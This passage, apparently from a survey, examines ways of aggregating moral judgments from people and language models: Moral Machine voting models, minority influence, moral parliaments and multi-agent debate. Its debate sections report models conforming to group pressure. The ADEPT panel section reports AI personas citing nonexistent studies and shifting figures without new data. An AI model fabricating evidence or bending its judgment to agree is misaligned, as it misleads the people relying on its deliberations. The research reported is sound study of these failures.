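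Some models disagree about morals. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports weak or negative correlations between two Qwen models and others, such as Gemma and Falcon, on moral questions from international surveys. One of the Qwen models is very small, though, and may correlate weakly with the others because its answers are almost random. An organiser looking for independent machine voters needs models that are good and also differ from each other, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this combination is hard to find.

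### Using correlation to set the weight

One could use these correlations to choose *w*. If the 40 machine ballots in the home-care profile should count only for their effective number, each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 39*r*). With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, each weight is about 0.06, and the 40 ballots together count as much as two and a half people. C then wins under every rule, as it does with any correlation above 0.08, because the weight is then below 0.25.

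But people share mistakes too, so it is unfair to discount only the machines' votes. Kohli estimated that ten people's votes count as 5.8, 4.8 or 4.0 independent votes, depending on which of three collections of questions they answer. These figures imply correlations between people of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 between models on the same collections. Applying the formula separately to 60 people and 40 machines gives a machine's vote 0.35, 0.55 or 0.78 of the weight of a person's.

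At weights of 0.35 and 0.55, instant runoff selects B, in which the AI talks to the patient first. At 0.78 it selects C, in which the AI keeps the secret whatever happens. Plurality selects C and head-to-head comparison selects B at all three weights. So under instant runoff, what happens to the patient would depend on which set of reading exercises the organiser used for the correlations.

The calculations also favor the machines, because forty machine ballots would have to include many copies of the same models, which are more alike than Kohli's nine. The method makes sense only if the ballots are evidence about a right answer. Forty cousins who agree because they grew up in the same village provide less evidence than forty strangers who agree, but nobody would take away their votes. Similarly, if a patient's sister and brother both send proxies that run on one model, the proxies may well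 make the same mistakes, but the siblings are still entitled to two votes.

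## Votes predicted from Moral Machine data

When a car's brakes fail, there is no time to hold a vote, so the result has to be predicted beforehand. The proxies in the previous section predicted one person's ballot from a description of that person. Noothigattu and colleagues' system for self-driving cars instead learns from choices people have already made and uses them to predict votes on new dilemmas. Other researchers have since combined the same choices in different ways, and their results suggest that the original method is less neutral than it first appears.

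### From thirteen dilemmas to one formula

Each session on the Moral Machine website shows a visitor 13 dilemmas. In each one, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, and the visitor picks which. Twenty types of character can appear, including a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a female doctor and a dog. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The system used 18,254,285 of these choices as ballots, from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

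Noothigattu and colleagues described every outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. They then gave each voter a weight β for each number. The voter's typical utility for an outcome *x* is the weighted sum:

μ(*x*) = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₂₃*x*₂₃

The model adds random noise to each outcome's utility μ, and the voter picks the outcome with the higher result. The chance that she picks *x* over *z* is Φ(μ(*x*) − μ(*z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two utilities are equal, she picks *x* half the time, and if μ(*x*) is higher by 1, she picks it 84 percent of the time. For each voter, the researchers chose the weights that made her actual answers most probable.

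Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one summary set. In an emergency, the car would use these weights to calculate a utility for each available outcome and choose the outcome with the highest utility. They intend this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it.

The formula can represent only some of the preferences a voter might have. Suppose an organiser applied it to the home-care case and scored the options only on how much the AI discloses, with 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A voter with a positive weight would rank A first, and one with a negative weight would rank C first. The formula could not rank B first for any voter, because a score that rises or falls in a straight line is never highest in the middle. To represent people who prefer B, the organiser would have to think in advance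 of another feature to include, such as whether the patient gets a chance to reconsider. The choice of features is also contentious for the crash dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their list includes gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who dies, and leaves out the probability and severity of injuries.

Averaging also gives some voters more influence than others. The noise is the same size for everybody, so the model can represent a very consistent voter only by giving her large weights, which move the average more. Suppose 40 voters have a weight of 3 for sparing pedestrians rather than passengers, and 60 have a weight of 1 for the opposite. The average is (40 × 3 − 60 × 1)/100 = 0.6 in favour of pedestrians, so the car spares them, although 60 of the 100 voters would usually spare the passengers. If each voter's model cast a noisy vote instead, the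 passengers would win by 50.5 percent to 49.5. Averaging could be defended as a way to count strength of feeling, but somebody who answers 13 questions by a simple rule, such as "always save the pedestrians", doesn't necessarily care more than somebody who finds each case difficult.

### Why the voting rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once there is a single summary model, even though it changed the winner in the 40-35-25 profile. Because of the noise, the model produces some rankings of the options more often than others, and one can treat these frequencies as the ballots of an electorate.

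The proof depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that places *a* above *b* has at least as many voters as the same ranking with the two exchanged.

The theorem covers two noise models, and the second, known as Plackett-Luce, is easier to calculate by hand. Give B a weight of 3, C a weight of 2 and A a weight of 1. First place goes to each option with a probability proportional to its weight, and second place goes to one of the remaining two in the same way. Sixty typical ballots would look like this:

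| B above C | Voters | B and C exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 20 | C, B, A | 15 |
| B, A, C | 10 | C, A, B | 5 |
| A, B, C | 6 | A, C, B | 4 |

The left-hand ranking has more voters in every row, so B swap-dominates C. B also swap-dominates A. B wins under plurality with 30 first choices, against 20 for C and 10 for A. It wins under Borda with 81 points, against 64 for C and 35 for A. It also wins both head-to-head votes, beating C by 36 to 24 and A by 45 to 15.

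By the theorem, the option with the highest modelled utility wins or ties for first place under any rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. Anonymity and neutrality are the conditions from May's theorem. A rule is monotonic if moving a winning option up somebody's ranking never makes it lose or makes a losing option win.

To see why, suppose a rule elected C and rejected B in the profile above. Five more voters rank B, C, A than rank C, B, A. Exchanging B and C on five of the B, C, A ballots moves C up and B down, so the rule, being monotonic, still elects C and rejects B. The same is true after exchanging them on the five surplus ballots in the second row and the two in the third. The two columns of figures have now changed places, so the profile is the original with the names B and C exchanged. Neutrality therefore requires B to win and C to lose, a contradiction.

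The theorem covers plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule. Instant runoff isn't monotonic, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, although it also elects B here.

In real ballots, there may be no option that swap-dominates another, as in the 40-35-25 profile. For example, B doesn't swap-dominate A, because 40 voters rank A, B, C and nobody ranks B, A, C. A doesn't swap-dominate B, because 25 voters rank B, C, A and nobody ranks A, C, B.

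The voting rules agree when applied to the summary model because it generates every ballot from the same few utilities plus noise. In effect, the model treats all disagreement as error around one true ranking. It treats somebody who ranks A first in the table above as a typical voter whose ballot has A first because of noise. It therefore represents two camps with firm and opposite views as one population with weak views. Conitzer and colleagues later made the same criticism of the reward models in RLHF.

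Noothigattu and colleagues considered summarising the voters with several models instead of one, which would keep groups with different preferences separate. But the theorem would no longer apply, and they left open how to combine the models.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the theorem to two weaker kinds of dominance. In the first, *a* dominates *b* if at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. In the second, *a* dominates *b* if at least as many voters place *a* first as place *b* first, at least as many place *a* in the top two as place *b* there, and so on down the ranking. When ballots are unrestricted, several well-known rules sometimes elect an option without electing the one that dominates it in the first sense. When ballots come from a suitable model, many rules again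 choose the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues think this helps designers, who can justify a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules at once. That seems too generous, because the rules agree only after the designer has removed the kind of disagreement among voters that would make the rules choose differently.

The summary model has one clear advantage over raw ballots. With Borda or Copeland's rule, its choice stays the same when losing options drop out. With raw ballots the choice can change, as the 60-to-40 profile showed for Borda. A car that counted raw ballots would make inconsistent choices, because it faces a different set of options in every emergency.

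### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 dilemmas. They drew voters at random, drew a ranking from each voter's fitted model, and used a Borda count of these rankings to estimate what the whole electorate would choose. The summary model picked the same winner in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten, so averaging rarely changed the winner. But both sides of the comparison use the same fitted models, so these figures don't measure how well the models predict real people or whether the choices are right.

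To test the fitting step, the researchers invented 20 voters with known preferences over ten features. The fitted models picked the correct winner among five options 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent of the time after 100. Moral Machine visitors made only about 14 comparisons each, and the system had to infer 23 weights from them, which is impossible without a further assumption. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few, and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. This assumption has the same drawback as the prior in Chen and colleagues' account of proxies, because a voter who has given little information will appear similar to everybody else.

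Another remedy is to ask fewer people more questions. Some of the same researchers helped 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. Models of these voters predicted about 90 percent of their choices. The voters also knew the subject and were affected by the results, which is rarely true of people who answer Moral Machine questions online.

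Studies from 2026 that reuse the Moral Machine data also work around the shortage of answers. The experiments in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* include only people who gave between 100 and 500 responses, which took at least eight sessions of 13 dilemmas. The models fitted to their answers should be better, but they describe unusually keen visitors. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* pools the answers within each country and treats the countries as voters. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose fitted model correctly predicts less than half of the answers it was trained on, which leaves 137 countries.

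Pooling people by country solves the statistical problem, but it also determines who gets a vote. A small country has the same vote as India, and a minority within a country has no vote of its own. The 10,000 simulated dilemmas are also quite abstract. Each outcome consists of 24 random numbers between −1 and 1, which may not describe a possible crash.

### How averaging treats a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine what averaging does when a population contains two camps of unequal size, and everyone within a camp has the same preferences. They treat each camp's weights as a vector. All vectors have the same length, which removes the extra influence of consistent voters described above, and only the direction of the average matters.

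The angle between two arrows measures disagreement. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, camps at 90 degrees disagree about half of them, and camps at 180 degrees disagree about all of them. The extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* derives how often the minority wins a disputed dilemma:

minority's share = (angle between majority and average) / (angle between majority and minority)

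Suppose the minority is 30 percent of the population. The average is 0.7 times the majority's arrow plus 0.3 times the minority's. When the arrows are at right angles, the average makes an angle with the majority's arrow whose tangent is 0.3/0.7, which is 23.2 degrees. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90, or about 26 percent, of the disputes. The same calculation for camps at 150 degrees gives a much worse result:

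| | Camps at 90° | Camps at 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas the camps disagree about | 50% | 83% |
| Angle between majority and average | 23.2° | 18.8° |
| Disputes the minority wins | 26% | 12.5% |
| All dilemmas that go against the minority | 37% | 73% |

The minority has less influence at 150 degrees, where it disagrees most with the majority, because its arrow points mostly in the opposite direction to the majority's. It shortens the average arrow without turning it much, and the average arrow's length doesn't affect any decision.

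Feffer and colleagues compare these shares with 30 percent, the minority's share of the population. If the population voted on each dilemma separately, the minority would win no disputes, so averaging treats it better than majority rule does. It is also not obvious that 30 percent would be fair. If the minority wants the car to spare men before women, I doubt many people would want it to win 30 percent of the disputes.

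The Moral Machine's voters may not be divided like this. If they had firm preferences and formed camps at 90 degrees, the average would depart from the majority's choice in about 13 percent of dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues found a mismatch of only 1.8 percent with two options. Their dilemmas were not spread evenly in every direction, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the voters were less sharply divided or that their fitted preferences were weak.

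With two camps, a designer could use the formula to correct this by placing the summary arrow 30 percent of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's, at 27 degrees in the first case and 45 in the second. The minority would then win exactly 30 percent of the disputes. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) uses a linear ranking rule to pursue proportionality over a series of decisions, and tests the rule on voters' weights learned from the Moral Machine and from surveys on kidney allocation.

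Some research compares models with the human average. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents models with up to 10,000 generated crash dilemmas and measures how much each of nine factors, such as age or legality, changes their choices. It then calculates the distance between each model's nine values and the human averages. If people do fall into camps, a model could match the averages exactly without agreeing with any camp.

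### When the camps exaggerate

The shares above assume that both camps report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also consider the case where each camp can report any arrow it likes. In the 90-degree case, the majority can report an arrow 25.4 degrees further from the minority than its true one. The average then matches the majority's true preferences exactly, and the minority wins nothing. They prove that the majority can get this result whatever the minority reports.

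The minority can exaggerate too, but it has less to pull with. If its share of the population is α, it can turn the average away from the majority's reported arrow by at most

sin⁻¹(α / (1 − α))

which is 25.4 degrees when α is 0.3. A stable outcome, in which neither camp could do better by changing its report, exists only if the angle between their true preferences is less than 180 degrees minus this figure, or 154.6 degrees here. In every stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Both camps in the table are within the limit, so the minority's 26 percent and 12.5 percent both fall to zero.

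Beyond the limit, no outcome is stable, because one camp or the other always has a reason to change its report. The limit is lower when the camps are closer in size, and is about 125 degrees for a minority of 45 percent. A stable outcome is therefore unlikely when sharply opposed camps are nearly equal in size, which is when people would most want a dependable procedure.

This part of the critique is more a warning about future uses than a finding about the existing data. Visitors to the website chose between two pictures at a time and had little reason to think any car would follow their choices. To exaggerate as the theory predicts, they would have needed to know the size and views of both camps. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a camp needn't coordinate, because each gains from the same exaggeration. They are right about the direction of the incentive, but one person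 among 1.3 million gains almost nothing. The danger would be greater if a manufacturer announced that the results were binding, or if one organisation controlled many ballots.

### Random dictators and medians

Feffer and colleagues discuss two ways to remove the incentive to exaggerate. The first is a random dictator, which works like the one-ballot lottery described earlier but draws one person's whole set of weights. A minority of 30 percent has a 30 percent chance of supplying the dictator, but after the draw everybody else's views count for nothing. They cite economists who think such a method leaves too much to chance, and one who doubts that it suits "momentous social decisions".

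How bad this is depends on how often one draws a name. If a manufacturer draws once for its whole fleet, the minority has a 70 percent chance of never winning a dispute. If each car draws a new name in each emergency, the minority wins about 30 percent of disputes over time, but two identical crashes may end differently. The families of the dead would be owed a better explanation than the result of a random draw.

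The second way is to take the median of each weight separately, so that the car's weight for a child is the middle one among the voters' weights for a child. No single voter can gain by misreporting, though a coordinated group may. A similar median rule worked well for single-peaked preferences, but here a minority can lose every dispute even when everybody is honest. If there are two uniform camps, the middle voter always belongs to the larger one, so the car adopts the majority's weights. Another version, the geometric median, picks the arrow with the smallest total distance from the voters' arrows, but individual voters can sometimes manipulate it.

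### Voting among moral theories

The voters in all these methods are people or groups of people, but in 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating moral theories as voters to help someone who is unsure which theory is true. Each theory ranks the options, and its ballot counts in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be right (her credence).

In the home-care profile, suppose a nurse has 40 percent credence in a theory that puts saving life first and ranks A, B, C. She has 35 percent in a theory of autonomy that ranks C, B, A, and 25 percent in a theory of care that ranks B, C, A. Gustafsson and Torpman have defended "my favourite theory", the approach of following the theory with the highest credence. The nurse would then choose A and tell the family, although she is 60 percent confident that this is the worst option. MacAskill recommends the Borda count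 because it avoids options that some theories consider unacceptable. Here it selects B.

The usual alternative is to multiply each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and add up the results. But that requires a common unit of wrongness across theories, and it is hard to see what the unit would be for Kantianism and utilitarianism. Borda doesn't need one because it uses rankings. It also avoids a problem with rules that elect the Condorcet winner, under which a person could become more confident in a theory and end up with an option that the theory ranks lower. This problem is the counterpart of Hervé Moulin's theorem about voters who do better by staying at home. The objection that voters can cheat mostly disappears too, because a moral theory has no motive to misreport its ranking, although a person who speaks for one might.

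Two other objections to Borda arise because it gives every theory the same gap between first and second place as between second and third. The points add information to a theory that only ranks the options, and discard some of the information in a theory that does more than rank them. Under the theory of autonomy, for example, A may be a serious violation and the difference between B and C trivial, but Borda treats the two gaps as equal.

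Borda also remains sensitive to which options are listed. A person deliberating alone can help B win by inventing any number of slightly worse versions of it. MacAskill suggests grouping options by the region of possibilities they occupy, so that near-copies don't count separately. That would help, but somebody still has to decide where the boundaries between regions lie, and on a moral question people may disagree about which differences are trivial.

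### A parliament built from 51,122 respondents

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried to give MacAskill's proposal an empirical test. They selected the 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas and had taken part only once, and scored how often each person's choices followed six principles:

| Principle | How a choice follows it |
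|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Saves the most lives, including animals |
| Classical utilitarianism | Saves the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Saves the most remaining years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifices the passengers rather than pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | Does the same, and otherwise avoids swerving |
| Contractarian deontology | Saves pedestrians who are crossing legally |

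To count remaining years of life, the researchers assumed that everybody lives to 85 and that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60. They averaged the scores over all respondents and gave each principle a matching number of seats in a parliament of 100. They also formed parliaments from individual respondents' scores. The parliaments then decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by Borda count or by "my favourite theory", a rule under which the largest group of delegates always decides.

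In one constructed dilemma, the car must kill either its three elderly passengers or two adults and a dog who are crossing legally. Under classical utilitarianism, the car should save the passengers, because they are three humans against two. Sentient utilitarianism ranks the two options equally, because there are three lives on each side. The other four principles favour the pedestrians, including hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts 100 years for the pedestrians and 75 for the passengers. If classical utilitarianism has 20 seats and each of the others has 16, the pedestrians win by 64 to 20 under majority vote or Borda. Under "my favourite theory", the passengers win, which violates four principles instead of one.

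Kuilman and colleagues compared the rules by counting how many principles each respected and violated on average. Borda seemed to suit more people's principles, but the counts varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six. They decline to say whether Borda is significantly better, because they think any such claim would be misleading. Their stronger reason is that the result depends on how they formulated the principles. The spread alone is a weak reason because, as they acknowledge, averages over so many respondents are very precise.

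Another problem with the comparison is that every dilemma has only two options, so Borda and majority vote can differ only in how they treat delegates who have no preference. In the study, a delegate under Borda could give an option 1, 0 or −1 points, so an indifferent delegate could give 0 to both. A majority vote that let such delegates abstain would always produce the same winner as Borda. The study therefore tests a rule about abstention and provides little evidence for or against MacAskill's argument, which depends on there being a compromise option, such as B, that Borda can select.

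The designers' decisions also affect the make-up of the parliament. A respondent who saves the larger group of humans will often score highly on all three kinds of utilitarianism, so this one preference can add seats for all three. Virtue ethics has no seats because Kuilman and colleagues could not turn it into a rule about crashes. They left out gender, fitness and social status because the six principles don't distinguish people by them, so if a respondent did choose by those features, no delegate votes as they would.

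A machine can misapply even a well-chosen principle. Kuilman and colleagues imagine a system that learns to treat "halfway across the crosswalk" as "crossing legally" because the two always occurred together in its examples. The delegates for contractarian deontology would then vote for a principle that nobody holds. The researchers conclude that it is premature to choose a voting system before solving such problems.

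Nick Bostrom introduced the moral parliament in 2009, and Newberry and Ord developed it in 2021. They wanted the delegates to debate before deciding. Kuilman and colleagues replaced the debate with choices that respondents had already made, so no delegate could persuade another.

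## Discussion before the vote

Discussion before a vote can change people's ballots by giving them new information or by putting them under social pressure. In the home-care case, suppose the nurse mentions that the patient stopped taking the tablets because they cause dizziness, and that the doctor could prescribe something else. Some supporters of telling the family would probably switch to B, and the organiser should welcome that. Suppose instead that the daughter bursts into tears, and three neighbours drop their support for secrecy because they don't want to contradict her. The totals change in both cases, and nobody can tell from the totals alone why people switched.

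Discussion also makes voters less independent, even when nobody feels pressured. In the jury theorem example, a majority of 11 independent voters was right about 75 percent of the time. If the 11 talk until they all agree, the discussion improves the result only if the answer they settle on is right more often than that.

Discussion doesn't reliably improve language models' answers. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), small models debated test questions for five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy stayed at 80 percent on medical questions, rose from 82 to 83 percent on common-sense questions and fell from 49 to 40 percent on formal logic. This may be partly because copies of a model have learned from the same text, so they have little new information to exchange. Discussion is more promising for the nurse, the daughter and the patient, because each knows things the others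 don't.

### Simultaneous rounds and speaking in turn

Organisers can run a discussion in simultaneous rounds:

1. Each voter reads the scenario and gives a verdict with reasons, without seeing anybody else's.
2. If everyone agrees, the discussion ends.
3. If they disagree, each voter reads what the others wrote and answers again, at the same time as everyone else.
4. The rounds continue until the voters agree or reach a limit.

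Or the voters can speak in turn:

1. One voter answers alone.
2. The next voter reads that answer before giving her own, and so on down the line.
3. If everyone agrees at the end of the round, the discussion ends. Otherwise the first speaker, who can now read all the other answers, starts another round.

With simultaneous rounds, every voter gives one independent opinion. When voters speak in turn, only the first speaker does.

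In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared the two methods across more than 30,000 debates between language models. They collected 3,272 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. A model could decide that the poster was at fault, that the poster was not, that everybody was, that nobody was, or that it needed more information. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs for up to four rounds. They were told to change a verdict if necessary, but not solely for the sake of agreement.

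Simultaneous rounds gave these results, as percentages of all 1,000 dilemmas:

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed its first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

These figures understate how lopsided the debates were, because a model had a reason to reconsider only when the two disagreed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT-4.1 in six.

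GPT-4.1 was much more likely to agree with the other models when they spoke in turn than when they answered simultaneously. Nearly 90 percent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with only 40 percent when GPT-4.1 did. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed immediately with either of the others about 90 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict more often when speaking in turn, but the number of changes leaves out most of the effect, because a model that adopts the previous speaker's verdict in its first answer has no earlier verdict to change.

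Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66 percent of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer. Seeing Claude's answer first made GPT-4.1 more likely to agree, but seeing GPT-4.1's answer first seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate a voter's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict from the influence of other voters. GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict were 9.2 times higher when another model had just chosen it in the same round, enough to raise a 30 percent chance to 80 percent. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. GPT-4.1 also tended to keep its own verdicts. Its odds of choosing a verdict were 8.3 times higher if it had given that verdict in the previous round, but only 1.3 times higher for each time another model had given it in an earlier round.

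An organiser who decides who speaks first can therefore influence the result without altering the ballots. In debates among all three models, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70 percent of dilemmas towards clearing the poster when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Rotating the order would share this advantage among the voters. Simultaneous rounds would remove it, but they favour whichever voter is least willing to change its verdict. GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in about 80 percent of its opening verdicts and hardly ever changed them, so when the models agreed, it was mostly because the other model had adopted GPT-4.1's verdict.

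Some of this agreement may have been genuine. In debates that started with disagreement and ended in consensus, the values that the two models cited became 30 to 60 percent more similar. In debates that never reached consensus, the increase was 6 to 17 percent. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because a model that changes its verdict must justify the new one, and two justifications of the same verdict are likely to overlap. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, on models that are now old. The difference between the two methods is large enough to take seriously, but current Claude and GPT models may behave differently.

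### The difference one ally makes

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied group pressure more directly. A model rated a moral dilemma on a seven-point scale, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and rated the dilemma again. The researchers assigned the copies' positions so that anywhere from none to all three supported the model's first answer. The more capable models resisted a majority but gave way when all three copies opposed them. One became more confident in its original answer when a single copy supported it. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who often conform to a unanimous group but resist if even one other person dissents.

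This gives the organiser an easy safeguard. If only one member of a discussion group wants to keep the patient's secret, adding a second who does may stop the first from giving in, at least if both are machine voters of this kind. But the organiser has then interfered with the make-up of the group.

Wang and Koch also tested how far an argument could move a model's rating. After an argument for a position at most two points from the model's own, its average rating moved 30 to 50 percent of the way towards that position. When the position was four or more points away, the rating moved only 7 to 24 percent of the way. In the home-care case, supporters of telling the family would presumably move to B more readily than to C. Discussion could therefore help a compromise win simply because it is close to everybody's starting point.

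### Groups of models accept more harm

Discussion can also push a whole group in one direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Working alone, each model wrote an argument about a dilemma and rated the proposed act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating. Every trial was run three times.

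Groups were more willing than models working alone to harm one person to help several in "personal" dilemmas, where the harm is direct, such as pushing somebody to their death to save five others. The odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone (2.0 for pairs and 1.8 for groups of three, not a statistically significant difference). If a model working alone rated such an act 5 or higher 30 percent of the time, a factor of 1.8 would raise that to about 44 percent. Groups showed no significant change in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many.

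One published discussion illustrates how this happens. In the scenario, a parent in occupied territory must hand over one of two children for fatal medical experiments, or lose both. Two copies of a model discuss whether handing over one child is acceptable. Their ratings, in order, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and one of them then gives a private rating of 7. In each turn, the copy praises the previous contribution and repeats much the same points about coercion and "moral resilience". Neither copy ever lowers its rating, and they raise hardly any new considerations after the first few turns.

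Human groups also become more utilitarian, but perhaps for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment that separated three possible causes: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, and being less reluctant to act. Only the first explained the change. When the researchers gave models similar scenarios, the explanation varied by model. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so produced the best outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some acts with the best outcome but also to some with the worst, so greater concern for consequences does not easily explain their change.

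The evidence that models differ from people here is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. When the researchers pooled all six models, the only significant change was in cases where acting did the most good and broke no rule, which resembles the human result. GPT-4.1's result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the study made many such comparisons.

It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from discussion. A model working alone wrote one argument, while a model in a group read and wrote arguments over six rounds and was told to reach agreement. A better comparison would have a single model argue with itself for six rounds. The experiment doesn't settle whether discussion would raise support for telling the family in the home-care case, because telling them is not direct physical harm. An organiser who lets models discuss that case should still check for a rise, since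 telling the family breaks a confidence for the sake of the patient's health.

### The ADEPT ventilator panels

The AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit, or ADEPT, combines a scenario, fixed options, personas, a discussion and a ballot in one system. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, tested it on a shortage of ventilators in an invented English health district. The district expects 58 patients who need a ventilator within 72 hours, and it has 32 machines. The panel must recommend one of four policies:

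1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess everybody every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to another patient if the first one's outlook worsens enough.
2. Rank patients by their chance of survival, and use a lottery if there is a tie for the last ventilator. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
3. Allocate ventilators once, by chance of survival, and never withdraw one in order to give it to somebody else.
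4. Follow policy 1, but add a point to the scores of essential workers.

Each panel had six personas, all running on OpenAI's o3 model. Each persona had a written description of its principles, the questions it should ask and the arguments it should avoid. The personas gave opening statements and then rebuttals, before voting by secret ballot and justifying their votes.

On the first panel, the disability-rights advocate opened by objecting that the survival scores were designed using patients without disabilities, so a disabled patient could look sicker than she was. The Catholic bioethicist said that moving a ventilator to another patient was too close to intentional killing. In the rebuttals, the consequentialist answered that policy 1 would save an estimated six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. The nurse proposed a version of policy 1 that gave each patient five to seven days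 on the ventilator. Nobody could vote for that version because the ballot contained only the original four policies.

Zohny then ran a second panel, in which a deontologist and a legal arbiter replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist.

| Policy | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reassess and reallocate | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| 2. Lottery for ties | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
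| 3. Allocate once | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| 4. Extra point for essential workers | None | None |

Both panels chose policy 2 by four votes to two, but only one persona who served on both, the disability-rights advocate, voted the same way each time. The nurse and the consequentialist switched from policy 1 to policy 2, and the virtue ethicist switched from policy 2 to policy 3.

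An organiser who recorded only the score, 4–2 for policy 2 both times, would also have missed a change on the main question, which was whether to move a ventilator from one patient to another. The personas took policy 2 to rule this out, so it differed from policy 3 mostly in how it broke ties. In effect, the first panel opposed reallocation by four votes to two, and the second opposed it unanimously.

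In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a summary for general readers, Zohny says that the nurse switched after the legal adviser explained the possible consequences of withdrawing a ventilator. That may be so, but the nurse's own justification, as Zohny quotes it, concerns the bond between patients and staff. The consequentialist did mention legal risk, along with public trust and the loss of traumatised staff. On the first panel, it had claimed that choosing policy 2 over policy 1 would lose six to nine lives. On the second, it put the loss at less than 2 percent of survivors, which is about one person at most with 58 patients. Nobody had given it new data, and Zohny calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient".

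### What two runs can show

The votes changed when the panel's membership changed, although the winner stayed the same. The new members may not have caused the change, because language models produce their answers partly at random, and the first panel might have voted differently if Zohny had run it again. In the extreme case where each of the four continuing personas chose between two policies by tossing a coin, three or more of them would change sides between two runs 31 percent of the time, whoever else was on the panel. Running each panel 50 times would show how much the votes vary by chance.

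The personas didn't vote before the discussion either, so the nurse on the second panel may have favoured policy 2 from the start rather than been persuaded. All six personas also ran on o3, and as Zohny acknowledges, policy 2 may have won twice because o3 prefers compromises that sound fair. Ruling this out would require human panels or panels that run on other models, since repeating the experiment with o3 would not be enough.

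Some of the evidence in the discussion was also false. The care ethicist cited "Papadimos et al., 2021" and "Cheung et al., 2020" to support its claims about distressed staff and public confidence, but Zohny found both attributions inaccurate. He says in the summary that the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. An invented study does more damage in a discussion than in a private ballot, because every voter who reads it may believe it. For the home-care case, the organiser could give all voters the same checked list of facts about the medication and have someone verify any new claim before the vote.

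### Delegates that rewrite each other's answers

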